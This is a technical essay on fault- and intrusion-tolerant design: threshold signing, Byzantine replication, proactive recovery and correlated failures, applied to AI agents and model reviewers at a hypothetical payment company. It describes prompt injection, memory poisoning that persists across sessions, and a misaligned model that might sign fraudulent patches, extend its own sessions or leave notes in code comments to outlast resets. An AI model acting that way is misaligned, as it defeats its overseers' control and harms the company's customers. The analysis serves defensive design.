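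A threshold scheme guarantees that fewer than k shares cannot produce a signature, but not that the holders who signed judged well. In the terms that Veríssimo and colleagues use, it prevents the theft of a privilege but not its abuse. If k is three, an intruder with two shares cannot release code, but three reviewers who approve a harmful patch, through malice or oversight, still produce a valid signature.

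It also doesn't guarantee that the reviewers saw the change they signed. A signature normally covers a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If a compromised web page displays a harmless patch but passes on the hash of a different one, all five reviewers can sign the wrong patch in good faith. Thieves have used this kind of deception to empty cryptocurrency wallets that needed several signatures. Each signing program should compute the hash itself, from the same file it gives its reviewer. Servers also usually run a compiled program, while reviewers read the source code. To check that the two match, several holders would have to compile the program separately and compare the results, which works only if compiling the same source always gives the same output.

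Old signatures stay valid, so an intruder could also reinstall an old release without forging anything. That release may contain a security hole that the company has since fixed. The signed message should therefore include a release number, and the servers should refuse any release with a lower number than the current one.

### Small trusted parts in large untrusted systems

The safety of a much larger system depends on the small piece of code that checks signatures and release numbers. Verissimo and colleagues developed this arrangement into the "wormhole" model. Most of the system, called the payload, may be slow or compromised. The wormhole is a small subsystem that offers a few simple services with much stronger guarantees. Components do most of their work in the payload and call the wormhole only for crucial steps. The wormhole can sit inside one machine or span several, connected by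 a protected channel, but it has to be simple enough for its designers to verify.

*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for a trusted part. All access to the resources it depends on must go through it; nothing outside it may be able to corrupt it, even through the requests it receives; and someone must have validated that it works. The first condition is easy to break by accident. For example, if the company's engineers can also install code through an emergency login, the signature check no longer controls what runs.

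Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, reduce the trusted part of each replica to little more than a counter and a secret key. Whenever the replica sends a protocol message, the counter issues a certificate that ties the message to the next number. It never reuses or skips a number, even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine. A group that keeps a common record then needs only 2f+1 replicas, instead of 3f+1, to tolerate f faulty ones.

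The larger group was necessary because a compromised replica could endorse request A in one quorum and request B in another. The counter prevents this because a replica can't use it to certify both requests under the same number. Two quorums of f+1 out of 2f+1 replicas may share only one member, but that is enough even if that member is compromised.

Suppose replica 0, the primary of three replicas, is compromised. It certifies request A as number 7 and sends it to replica 1. It tries to make replica 2 process request B instead, but its counter can certify B only as number 8. Replica 2 has processed everything up to 6 and won't process 8 until it receives 7. Replica 1 forwards A to replica 2 with its own approval, so both honest replicas process A first and B second. If number 7 never reached replica 2, replica 2 would wait rather than build a conflicting ledger.

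Gupta and colleagues objected in 2023 that these smaller groups can leave a client without an answer. Two of three replicas are enough to carry out a request. If one of those two is compromised and stays silent, and the third never received the request, the client gets one reply and waits indefinitely for a second. Bessani and colleagues reply that some protocols with 3f+1 replicas have the same weakness. The weakness arises because these protocols don't ensure that every honest replica processes every request, and designers can correct this without adding replicas. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019) shows that trusted parts cannot increase the number of tolerated faults unless more than two thirds of the participants have one.

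Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that the counter is an additional point of failure. If replica 0's counter breaks and issues number 7 twice, replicas 0 and 1 can form a quorum for A while replicas 0 and 2 form one for B. A single compromised machine can then split the honest replicas, which it could not do in an ordinary group of four that doesn't rely on counters. Replicas are also likely to use the same make of counter, so one design flaw could break every counter in the group.

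Veronese and colleagues found that isolating the counter better made their system much slower. When the counter ran in a separate virtual machine on the same computer, a request took 2.3 milliseconds, but a malicious administrator could interfere with the counter. Putting the counter in a security chip on the mainboard prevented this, but the chips of the time allowed only one increment every 3.5 seconds, and a request took 1.6 seconds. Neither version withstood an attacker with physical access.

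If a trusted program stores its state on an ordinary disk, an attacker can also restore an old copy and make the program repeat itself. According to *Chimera* (2026), trusted counters are the most common defence against this as well. The program compares the number in the saved copy with the current count. But advancing the counter and saving the state are separate steps, and an attacker can exploit the gap between them to save several states under one number and later restore the wrong one.

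### Ordinary code around an untrusted model

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 at Google DeepMind, applies a similar division to AI agents. The trusted part is ordinary software, and the untrusted part includes a language model that reads outside text. CaMeL is meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or email that an agent will read.

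*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a planning model receives the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts facts from outside text but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, carries out the plan and makes all the tool calls. It tags every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on those tags.

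Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the team's messages and send him a meeting time. The plan has three steps: read the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the note. Text planted in the messages can't add a step, because the planning model never reads them. It might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but that address is tagged as coming from an untrusted source, and a policy can block anything from being sent to it. The payment company could similarly require that the account number for a refund come from the ledger, not from a customer's email.

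*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the design for companies that can't retrain the models they use, since it works without access to a model's internals, but warns that Python's flexibility makes plans hard to analyse before they run. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a related limit: CaMeL checks each tool call only when it happens. A rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed" applies to the whole plan, so no single call can break it.

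Their extension translates the plan into a finite set of states. Before any tool runs, a program called a model checker checks every possible path through those states for rule violations. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path as feedback and revises the plan. The translation simplifies loops cautiously, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Both versions assume that the user's request and some of the tools are trustworthy. They offer less protection if the planning model is misaligned, because the tags record where a value came from, not what the planner intends. In the extension, fixed values that the planner writes into the plan count as trusted. A policy that limits the action itself, such as a maximum refund, still applies regardless of who wrote the plan.

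### Replicating the access-control service

Rules in ordinary code help only while nobody has compromised the machines that enforce them. SAGA is an access-control service for AI agents. Its central component, the Provider, records who owns each agent and which other agents may contact it. The Provider also hands out the one-time keys that agents need to start a conversation. The original design trusts the Provider completely. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines how to keep the service working correctly if an intruder controls part of it.

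The most thorough of their designs, SAGA-BFT, replicates the Provider and leaves the models unchanged. It has 3f+1 replicas of the database and 3g+1 replicas of the controller, the software that applies the contact rules. Access decisions stay correct if at most f database replicas and g controller replicas are compromised. A compromised replica can still leak the personal data it holds.

In tests of the database part, with four replicas, SAGA-BFT handled about 1 percent as many of the most common requests as the ordinary version. That is far worse than the 3 percent slowdown that Castro and Liskov measured for their file server. But Laws and colleagues used different database software for the two versions, so the figure doesn't isolate the slowdown caused by reaching agreement. The delay looks more acceptable, because in a simulated worldwide deployment the service added about 2.5 seconds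 to a task instead of 0.3, while the language models' computation took between 8 and 34 seconds. Laws and colleagues suggest reserving full replication for the most sensitive agents.

Alternatives with less overhead detect a compromised Provider after it has misbehaved. The system kept about 95 percent of its normal capacity with a monitor that compares requests with the resulting database changes, and about 85 percent with auditing. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and makes requests with known correct answers, for example by revoking an agent and then trying to contact it.

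If the Provider mishandles 30 percent of requests at random and the auditor makes three effective checks every 15 seconds, each round of checks has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, of catching it. By the paper's formula, detection takes 23 seconds on average. If the Provider mishandles 1 percent of requests, detection takes more than eight minutes on average, and a single improper contact may do the damage before then.

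### Why deterministic services are easier to replicate

All these methods depend on each access-control request having one correct answer, determined by the stored rules, the number of contacts used so far and the request itself. Honest replicas therefore give identical answers, unlike honest reviewers of a patch, who may disagree. An auditor can prepare the answer beforehand, and a monitor can recalculate it from a log.

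Deterministic services are also easier to diversify. Veronese and colleagues note that an extra replica costs far more than its hardware, because someone has to write and maintain different software for it, and they expect most systems to settle for f = 1. The extra software is affordable for a short program with an exact specification. Separate teams can each write a version and check that the outputs are identical.

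The payment company's rule, "three valid approvals, a higher release number and all tests passed", is deterministic once the test results are recorded, so replicated gates can apply it and agree. The reviewers still have to judge whether the new rounding code steals fractions of a cent.

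## Models of periodic rejuvenation

A design that tolerates f compromised replicas is safe only while no more than f are compromised at once, and over several years an attacker can take replicas one at a time and keep them. Suppose an intruder has a 1 percent chance each month of taking each of four replicas, independently, and nobody ever repairs one. After five years, the probability that the intruder holds at least two of the four is 61 percent, which is worse than the 45 percent for a single server. If the owner restores all four to a clean state every month, the probability that the intruder takes at least two in the same month at any point over the same five years is 3.5 percent.

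Engineers call this scheduled restoration rejuvenation. It goes ahead whether or not anyone has noticed a compromise.

### An attacker who moves

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced the mobile adversary, the attacker that most of this theory assumes. This attacker can completely control up to a fixed fraction of the machines in a network at once, and can move to different machines in every round. When the attacker leaves a machine, the machine reboots from read-only memory. Over the years, the attacker may control every machine at some point.

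If that fraction is small enough, the network can keep its data both secret and correct indefinitely. The proof requires that defenders clean machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones, and that the reboot is trustworthy. A rebooted machine needs fresh random numbers, because the attacker may have copied the old ones. Every machine must also be able to erase old data, or an attacker who arrives later could collect what the machine held in earlier rounds.

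*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applied the idea to keys split among several holders. In the earlier example, the secret 5 lay on the line 5 + 3x, and three holders had the shares 1, 4 and 0 (modulo 7). To refresh the shares, the holders add a random line with height 0 at x = 0, say 2x, which has heights 2, 4 and 6 at their positions. The new shares are 3, 1 and 6, which lie on the line 5 + 5x, so any two holders can still recover the 5. An intruder who stole holder 1's old share and later steals holder 2's new one has 1 and 1, and the line through them has slope 0 and gives the wrong secret, 1.

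In the full protocol, each holder contributes a random line and the holders add the lines together, so nobody chooses the total. The holders then erase their old shares. If a secret must last five years and the shares are refreshed weekly, an attacker has one week rather than five years to collect enough of them. But an intruder who remains on a machine can read its new share too, so the owner has to clean the machines as well as refresh the shares.

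Refreshing the shares of a secret takes little time. Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, measured it at less than 30 milliseconds on six old 500 MHz computers. If two shares reveal the secret and an attacker can steal one share per second, refreshing every 1.9 seconds is enough to protect it and uses 1.6 percent of the time.

### Restoring a running server

Restoring a whole server takes longer because it has code, keys and a large amount of stored data. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* adds scheduled recovery to their replication algorithm. A hardware timer interrupts a replica and starts a small program in read-only memory. This program saves the replica's data to disk and reboots the machine with clean code from a write-protected disk. The replica then replaces its keys, since an intruder may have copied them. Finally, it compares its data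 with the other replicas' and fetches correct copies of anything out of date or corrupt.

Meanwhile, the replica keeps and uses its old data. Most recovering replicas were never compromised, and if an honest one discarded its data, the recovery itself could push the number of faulty replicas above f.

The original algorithm allowed f compromised replicas over the lifetime of the system, whereas the new one, which adds recovery, allows f within a "window of vulnerability". This window is the longest time from a replica's compromise to its recovery, plus twice the interval between routine key changes. The extra time is included because messages forged with stolen keys can remain acceptable for a while after the replica has recovered.

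Castro and Liskov tested four replicas of a file server and simulated the reboot with a 30-second pause. With 205 MB of files, a recovery took 43 seconds and the window was 4 minutes. With 1 GB, a recovery took 144 seconds, most of it spent checking and fetching data, and the window grew to 10.5 minutes. An attacker can also lengthen the window by flooding the network, but the replicas can time each other's recoveries and alert an administrator.

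### Six replicas, ten minutes each

A rebooting replica can't answer requests. A group of four replicas needs three to agree on any decision, so it stops if one is rebooting while a compromised one doesn't respond. Sousa worked out how many replicas a group needs to avoid this when up to k may be recovering at once.

The group must be able to decide without the f compromised replicas and the k recovering ones, so a quorum can have at most n−f−k members. Two quorums of that size share at least 2(n−f−k) − n = n−2f−2k members. As before, they must share at least f+1 replicas so that at least one is honest, which gives n ≥ 3f+2k+1. The k counts twice because the two decisions may happen at different times, with different replicas absent each time.

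For f = 1 and k = 1, the formula gives six replicas, which decide by quorums of four. If the replicas recover one at a time and each takes ten minutes, a full cycle takes an hour. An attacker defeats the system by controlling two replicas at once. The attacker's best plan is to take a replica that has just returned to service, which leaves at most 50 minutes to take a second before the first shuts down again. Sousa's design rule adds a margin by requiring that an attacker be unable to compromise f+1 replicas within one cycle plus one recovery, which here is 70 minutes. An attacker who takes one replica every two hours never holds two at once, however long the attack continues.

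More replicas allow a shorter cycle, because more of them can recover together:

| Recovering at once (k) | Replicas needed for f = 1 | Full cycle | Cycle plus one recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 2 | 8 | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 4 | 12 | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |

The first two extra replicas save 20 minutes, while the next four save only 10.

The owner can also restore a replica early if it behaves suspiciously. *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, describes a design that requires accusations from f+1 replicas, so the compromised ones can't force an honest one offline by themselves. If f+1 replicas have definite proof of misbehaviour, the recovery starts at once. If they only suspect it, the recovery waits for a reserved slot in the schedule, because the accused replica may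 be healthy and the group can't spare too many healthy replicas at once.

With six replicas, these reserved slots double the cycle to two hours. This improves protection against an intruder whose misbehavior is easy to detect, but weakens it against one who behaves normally until the last moment, which is the kind of intruder the scheduled recoveries are meant to stop.

### Clocks that an intruder can slow down

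Sousa calls a system exhaustion-safe if no more than f of its replicas can ever be compromised. He proved that no intrusion-tolerant system can have this property under the asynchronous model, in which messages and calculations may take any length of time. Because a run of the system can then last any length of time, an attacker could compromise any number of replicas before it ends.

Hourly recovery assumes that the replicas' clocks are accurate. A compromised replica that controls its own clock can slow it down and delay its recovery for days. This attack takes little effort and is hard to notice, because the software that might detect the delay reads the same clock. In simulations by Verissimo and colleagues, more than f replicas were compromised about 80 percent of the time when the attacker slowed clocks by a factor of 1,000. The attack had no effect when a separate trusted component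 (a "wormhole") kept the time and carried out the recoveries.

*APSS*, a share-refreshing protocol by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, works correctly however slow the network is, so it withstands some attacks that would defeat protocols with fixed deadlines. Sousa replies that refreshing helps only if it happens often enough, which an asynchronous system can't guarantee. Both points seem right, since the protocol keeps each refresh correct but something outside it has to make sure the next refresh happens.

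The payment company should therefore end its agents' sessions from a machine that the agents can't reach. An agent that can edit the schedule, or get an extension whenever it reports an unfinished task, controls its own window of vulnerability.

### Restoring the same flaw

The 70-minute figure is useful only if compromising the second replica takes the attacker about as much effort as compromising the first. It often takes much less, because finding a flaw in a program may take weeks, while exploiting it again on another copy may take seconds. Rebooting from the same disk image removes the intruder but not the flaw, so the intruder can return as soon as the machine is running.

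Verissimo and colleagues therefore recommend that each recovery also change something, such as where the program keeps its code and data in memory, so that an attack prepared for the old layout fails. *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System* (Platania, Obenshain and colleagues) combines scheduled recovery with a compiler that produces varied versions of the same program. Castro and Liskov consider such randomisation weak by itself but effective alongside recovery, because the attacker has to defeat each new version before the next one replaces it.

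This problem is worse for AI agents. If an agent follows an instruction planted in a web page, restarting the agent leaves the instruction on the page, and the new instance may read it within a minute. Six reviewers that read the same planted comment in a patch may all be compromised at once, and restarting them every hour would not help. The company also has to find and remove the source of the instruction.

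### What a reset removes from an AI agent

For a server, the known good state is a copy of the software that its owner checked before anyone could tamper with it. An AI agent has several parts, and the known good state has to be defined separately for each.

| Part of the agent | What a reset removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the text the model is working from in the current session | Planted instructions and everything else in that text | The document the instructions came from |
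| Long-term memory: notes that later sessions can retrieve | Notes written since the backup that the owner restores | False notes that were already in the backup |
| Tools and credentials | Stolen passwords and altered settings, if the owner replaces them | Changes the agent has already made with them |
| Weights | Tampering with the running copy | Every fault in the original weights |

An agent's context is the easiest part of it to reset, because the owner only has to end the session and start a new one. This also removes any drift in the agent's behaviour caused by what accumulated in the context over a long session. But it does not clear the long-term memory that many agents now keep.

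**Long-term memory.** Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how far the effects of a single poisoned observation carry into later sessions. They assembled 155 runs, each with 3 to 60 consecutive task sessions, covering office work, travel, banking and team messaging. In one session of each run, a tool returned a result containing a harmful instruction. The attacker did nothing more, and every later session began with a fresh context plus whatever the memory system retrieved. In 31 of the runs, the memory already held an average of about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation.

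All five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested were susceptible to planted text, though to very different degrees. Adapting the text to the memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2 to 31 percent. In their example, an email misrepresents where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might misdirect one invoice, while an agent that stores the false preference might misdirect all of them from then on.

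They also distinguish persistence, where the original false note stays in memory, from propagation, where the agent acts on the note and records what it did as a new one. Propagation makes cleanup harder because deleting the original note leaves the later notes that came from it. The owner has to restore a backup from before the first exposure or trace every note to its source.

Waiting doesn't reliably help either. *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, a 2026 paper on agents with persistent memory, tested this by planting a harmful rule, giving the agents several rounds of harmless work, and then sending the request meant to trigger the rule. Success rates fluctuated and sometimes fell, but they did not generally decline as the number of harmless rounds grew. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that cutting old entries, summarising them or ranking them by relevance does not reliably remove malicious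 instructions. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused widely used assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to store false memories about a user that outlasted the session.

How an agent loads its memory affects whether a restart automatically brings back poisoned notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes puts its stored memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so any poisoned note in it returns with each restart. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when it searches for it. Poisoned notes influenced later sessions in both agents.

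**Tools and credentials.** Castro and Liskov's replicas change their keys at every recovery. The company can similarly give each session its own short-lived passwords and cancel them when the session ends. Cancelling them doesn't undo anything the agent did while they were valid, such as opening a second account, scheduling a job to run next week or sending a payment. The company can use its logs to reverse some of these changes, but it can't count on getting the money back.

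Reloading the weights from a verified file removes any tampering with the running copy, but it also restores any misalignment from training. An older version of the model helps only if it predates the misalignment, and the company may not have a version it knows to be good. In terms of Sousa's rule, the attacker needs no time to compromise a misaligned model, because every restored instance is compromised from the start, however often the model is restarted.

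A reset can still interrupt a misaligned model whose scheme takes several sessions, because clearing the context and memory removes the obvious ways of carrying information from one session to the next. But the next instance has the same weights, so it may form the same plan again, or it may find notes that the last one left in a code comment. A harmful act that fits into one session, such as the patch that diverts fractions of a cent, doesn't require carrying over any information.

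### Lost work

Castro and Liskov's replicas lose almost nothing in a recovery, because honest replicas hold identical data and each can check its copy against the others. Agents' memories differ even when all the agents are honest, so a majority vote can't identify false notes. The owner has to choose between keeping notes that may be poisoned and throwing away useful ones.

Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to read the code and earlier decisions before it can do anything useful. A reset every two hours then takes up a sixth of its time, and an hourly reset takes up a third. The old instance can shorten this by handing information to the new one. It is safer to pass on only what other software can check, such as the code, the test results and a list of open tasks that staff wrote, because a summary written by the old instance can carry the planted instruction across. *Zombie Agents* recommends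 recording where each memory came from and checking any tool call that a retrieved memory has influenced. That would let the owner keep more of the memory, as long as the agent can't alter the record of sources.

Erasing everything would also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Ostrovsky and Yung faced a similar conflict, since their machines had to erase old data for security but needed the history for recovery. In their solution, each machine erases its own copy while the network preserves the information. The company can more simply archive full session logs where investigators can read them but agents can't.

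### Replacing one model by another

If the fault is in the weights, the company can replace the model. This helps if the new model lacks the fault, which depends on whether models from different developers fail independently. The new model should also start with a clean memory, or it will inherit any harmful content in the old model's notes.

Replacing a model after finding a fault in it is sensible. Rotating models on a schedule, by analogy with scheduled recovery, is more doubtful. Suppose one of the company's three models is misaligned, and the company can't tell which. If it picks one at random and keeps it, there is a one-in-three chance that it deploys the misaligned model. If it cycles through all three, switching every week, the misaligned model is certain to be deployed a third of the time.

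Rotation therefore helps against harm that requires more than a week of uninterrupted control. But if a single fraudulent patch is enough to cause harm, rotation raises the chance of exposure from one in three to a certainty. The company would do better to run the three models side by side and require at least two to approve each patch, so that the misaligned one never has sole control.

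## Probability models of failures that coincide

Running three models side by side protects the company only if they don't make the same mistake on the same patch. In the earlier comparison of majority and veto, a majority of three honest reviewers let through 2.8 percent of harmful patches if their mistakes were independent, and 10 percent if they always coincided. Real reviewers fall between these two cases. Even when they are kept apart, their mistakes aren't independent, because some patches are harder to judge than others.

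### Hard inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without contact, and a voter takes the majority of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such programs fail together. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of potential programmers whose version would fail on input x.

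Suppose two teams come from this population at random. On any particular input x their failures are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². But a system in use receives many inputs, and θ differs between them. Averaged over all inputs, one version fails with a probability equal to the mean of θ, and both fail with a probability equal to the mean of θ². The variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which gives

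P(both fail) = (mean θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value we would get if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think equal difficulty is unlikely in most applications.

For example, suppose 2 percent of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability θ = 0.5, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01 percent of inputs, but the true figure is 2 percent × 0.5², or 0.5 percent, which is fifty times as much. One version's failure shows that the input is hard, so the chance that the other version fails too rises from 1 percent to 50 percent.

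Voting doesn't help here. On a hard input, the chance that at least two of the three versions fail is one half, so a majority vote fails on 1 percent of inputs, as often as a single version. How much voting helps depends on how difficulty is spread across inputs. In each row below, a single version fails on 1 percent of inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of a very large group fails |
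|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.28% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 1.12% | 1.25% |

On hard inputs where θ is above 0.5, most versions are wrong, and each extra version makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee call such a case "perhaps highly unlikely". They also show that if θ never exceeds 0.5, majority voting is on average no worse than a single version. If θ is above 0.5 for some inputs and below it for others, extra versions help with the easier inputs and hurt with the harder ones. In one of their invented distributions, the failure rate falls until there are seven versions and then rises.

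Even mild variation between inputs makes a large difference to a very reliable system. In another of their examples, at most one in ten programmers' versions fail on any given input, and a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With coincident failures, it takes seventeen versions to be that reliable.

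For the payment company, the inputs are patches and the versions are reviewers. If the reviewers are models from different developers, θ(x) is the share of all the models developers might have produced that would misjudge patch x. The formula also covers instances of a single model. Its main assumption, that errors on a given patch are independent, holds almost exactly there, because fresh instances choose their words at random separately. Their errors are still correlated across patches, because some patches mislead the model far more often than others. If a fault in the weights makes every instance approve a certain kind of theft, θ is 1 for those patches, and a hundred instances catch no more of these thefts than one.

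All these figures are averages over randomly chosen versions. Two particular versions might fail on entirely separate inputs and never fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that θ is hardly ever measurable in practice, since this would take a large number of independently developed versions of the same program. They conclude that a project can't argue from two failure rates of one in a thousand to a joint rate of one in a million. It has to measure the pair it has built. (AI has made it cheaper to produce versions in bulk, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, counted 429 coincident failures where independence predicts 115.)

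### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw every version from the same population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) allow two populations, A and B, whose members work by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

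P(both fail) = (mean θ_A) × (mean θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose again that each method has a θ of 0.5 on 2 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the two versions fail together on 0.5 percent of inputs, as before. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the versions fail together on 0.25 percent. If they share none, the versions never fail together, which is better than they would do if their failures were independent.

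In the last case, the company could multiply the two failure rates and know that the true rate of joint failure was no higher. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system. But whatever the covariance, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. For systems in which one working version is enough, Littlewood and Miller prove that a designer with equally good methods should use all of them and spread the versions across them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC.

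A release gate that needs every reviewer's approval is such a system for safety, since one sound reviewer is enough to stop a harmful patch. A majority gate, however, can miss more harmful patches with different models than with copies of one model. Suppose each of three models misses 1 percent of harmful patches. Models A and B share one blind spot, A and C share another, and B and C share a third, each covering a separate 0.5 percent of harmful patches. Patches in any blind spot get past two of the three reviewers, so the majority gate misses 1.5 percent. Three copies of model A would miss only 1 percent. If all three different models have to approve, the gate misses none, because no blind spot is common to all three. This is a further reason to give every reviewer a veto where the company can tolerate the delays.

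The quality of each version also matters. Suppose two A versions fail together on 0.5 percent of inputs, and one of them is replaced with a version made by method B, which is weaker. The B version makes most of its mistakes on inputs that are not hard for A, but it also fails on 60 percent of the inputs that are. The new pair fails together on 2 percent × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.6 percent, of inputs. A company that adds a much weaker model for the sake of variety may likewise make joint failures more common.

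Testing can also make versions less diverse while improving each one. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. If every developer tests on the same public benchmarks and fixes the mistakes it finds, the models improve, but the remaining mistakes are ones the benchmarks miss, and the models are then more likely to share them.

### Common-cause fraction and effective votes

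Engineers seldom know θ for every input, so they summarise dependence in a single number. The usual one in nuclear power and other process industries is the common-cause fraction, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all its duplicates too. If a component fails with probability p, two of them both fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1−β)p)².

If each component fails with probability p = 1 percent and a fraction β = 10 percent of those failures have a common cause, the common cause makes a pair of components fail together 0.1 percent of the time, and independent failures add 0.008 percent. Adding more components would reduce only the independent part, so the joint failure rate can't fall below βp, and the same kind of limit applies to a whole design.

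Engineers estimate β from records of past failures or by scoring a system's design and operation against a checklist. Using a single β means assuming that every shared cause disables the whole group. More detailed models therefore use separate fractions for failures of exactly two components, exactly three and so on. This matters for voting, because a cause that disables two of three reviewers defeats a majority vote but not a rule that lets any one reviewer block an action.

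The second summary number is the effective number of votes. Suppose k reviewers have errors with a mean pairwise correlation of φ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of their average error is then (1+(k−1)φ)/k times the variance of one reviewer's error. For independent reviewers the factor would be one divided by their number. The group's average is therefore as steady as that of

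k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

independent reviewers. With k = 5 and φ = 0.25, five reviewers are worth 2.5. However many the company adds, the effective number stays below 1/φ, which here is 4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and finds that nine language models acting as judges were worth 2.18 votes.

The formula works best when every pair has about the same correlation. Six models from one developer and one from another could have the same mean φ as seven moderately similar models, but would behave very differently in a vote. The formula also measures how steady an average is, not how often a majority is wrong. For versions drawn at random, φ equals the variance of θ divided by m(1−m), where m is the mean of θ. In the example where 2 percent of inputs are hard, φ is 0.49 and three versions count as 1.5 effective votes, but a majority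 of the three fails exactly as often as one version.

### Sets that can fail together

A designer can also do without probabilities and list the groups of replicas that may fail together. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, call these groups fail-prone sets and give as examples servers that share an administrator or have the same hardware and software. The design has to survive the complete compromise of any one set on the list, but need not survive the compromise of two at once. The usual limit of f faulty replicas is the special case in which the list contains every possible group of f.

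For replicas that must agree among themselves over a slow network, the condition n > 3f becomes the rule that no three of the sets may cover all the replicas. As before, one decision may have to go ahead while the first set is silent, and another while the second set is silent. If the only replicas that took part in both decisions belong to a third set, and that set is compromised, its members can tell each side something different. For replicas that only store data for clients to read and write, Malkhi and Reiter show that the three-set rule is enough if the data are signed, so that a compromised replica can't alter them unnoticed. If the data are unsigned, no four sets may cover all the replicas. *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000) applies the same kind of list to groups that compute a result jointly, and its protocols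 need the three-set rule when members may actively cheat.

Suppose the company runs seven models from three developers that must reach agreement in this way, and it accepts that all the models of any one developer may fail together. The three developers' sets cover all seven models, so no protocol can give the guarantee. By the usual count, seven models tolerate any two compromised ones, because 7 = 3·2+1, but at least one developer supplies three or more.

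Seven models from four developers satisfy the rule, because any three developers leave out at least one model. But the company also has to define its quorums by developer. If one developer supplies four of the seven models and they stop responding, the other three can't form an ordinary quorum of five. Malkhi and Reiter solve this by treating each group as a single member. With four developers, a quorum consists of one model from each of any three developers. Any two such quorums share at least two developers, at most one of which is compromised. The company could run just one model from each developer, since the other three models add no protection against a compromised developer.

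Fewer developers are enough if there is a trusted voter that hears from every honest reviewer, as the release gate might. In that case no two sets may cover all the replicas. With only two developers, the gate would see one developer's models accept a patch and the other's reject it, and it couldn't tell which were lying. With three, at least two developers' models are sound and outvote the third's. A veto gate that may stop at any time needs even less. The earlier counts each have an equivalent in sets:

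| Earlier count | What the design does | Rule for fail-prone sets | Developers needed if any one may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| f+1 | Blocks wrong outputs but may stop | No single set covers all replicas | 2 |
| 2f+1 | Lets a trusted voter find the right output | No two sets cover all replicas | 3 |
| 3f+1 | Lets replicas agree among themselves | No three sets cover all replicas | 4 |

The gate should give each developer one vote. If it counted models, a developer with four of the seven could outvote everyone else.

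Replicas from different developers can also fail together. Suppose the models of two of the four developers run in the same cloud account. Whoever controls the account controls both, so the two developers' replicas form a fail-prone set. That set and the two remaining developers together cover all the replicas, so the three-set rule fails again. The same happens if two developers start from the same openly published weights. Honest mistakes can also create a fail-prone set. If developer A's reviewer is misaligned and B's may overlook the same harmful patch, A and B form a set, and with C they cover a three-developer gate.

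The method replaces a doubtful probability with a list that may be incomplete. If all current models could share a blind spot because they were trained on much the same text, a single set contains every model and none of the rules in the table holds. The company has to decide whether to list that set, since the answer doesn't follow from the theorem, but measurements of how often models make the same mistakes can help. Malkhi and Reiter also warn that the list shows an attacker which failures the system can't survive, so the coding agents should not be able to read the gate's configuration.

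### Variants that an attack cannot defeat together

*How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* (Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues, 2006) describes one easy way to make replicas differ, which is to build the same source code with different compilers. Like the varied memory layouts that accompany scheduled recovery, this makes it less likely, but still possible, that one attack works on every replica.

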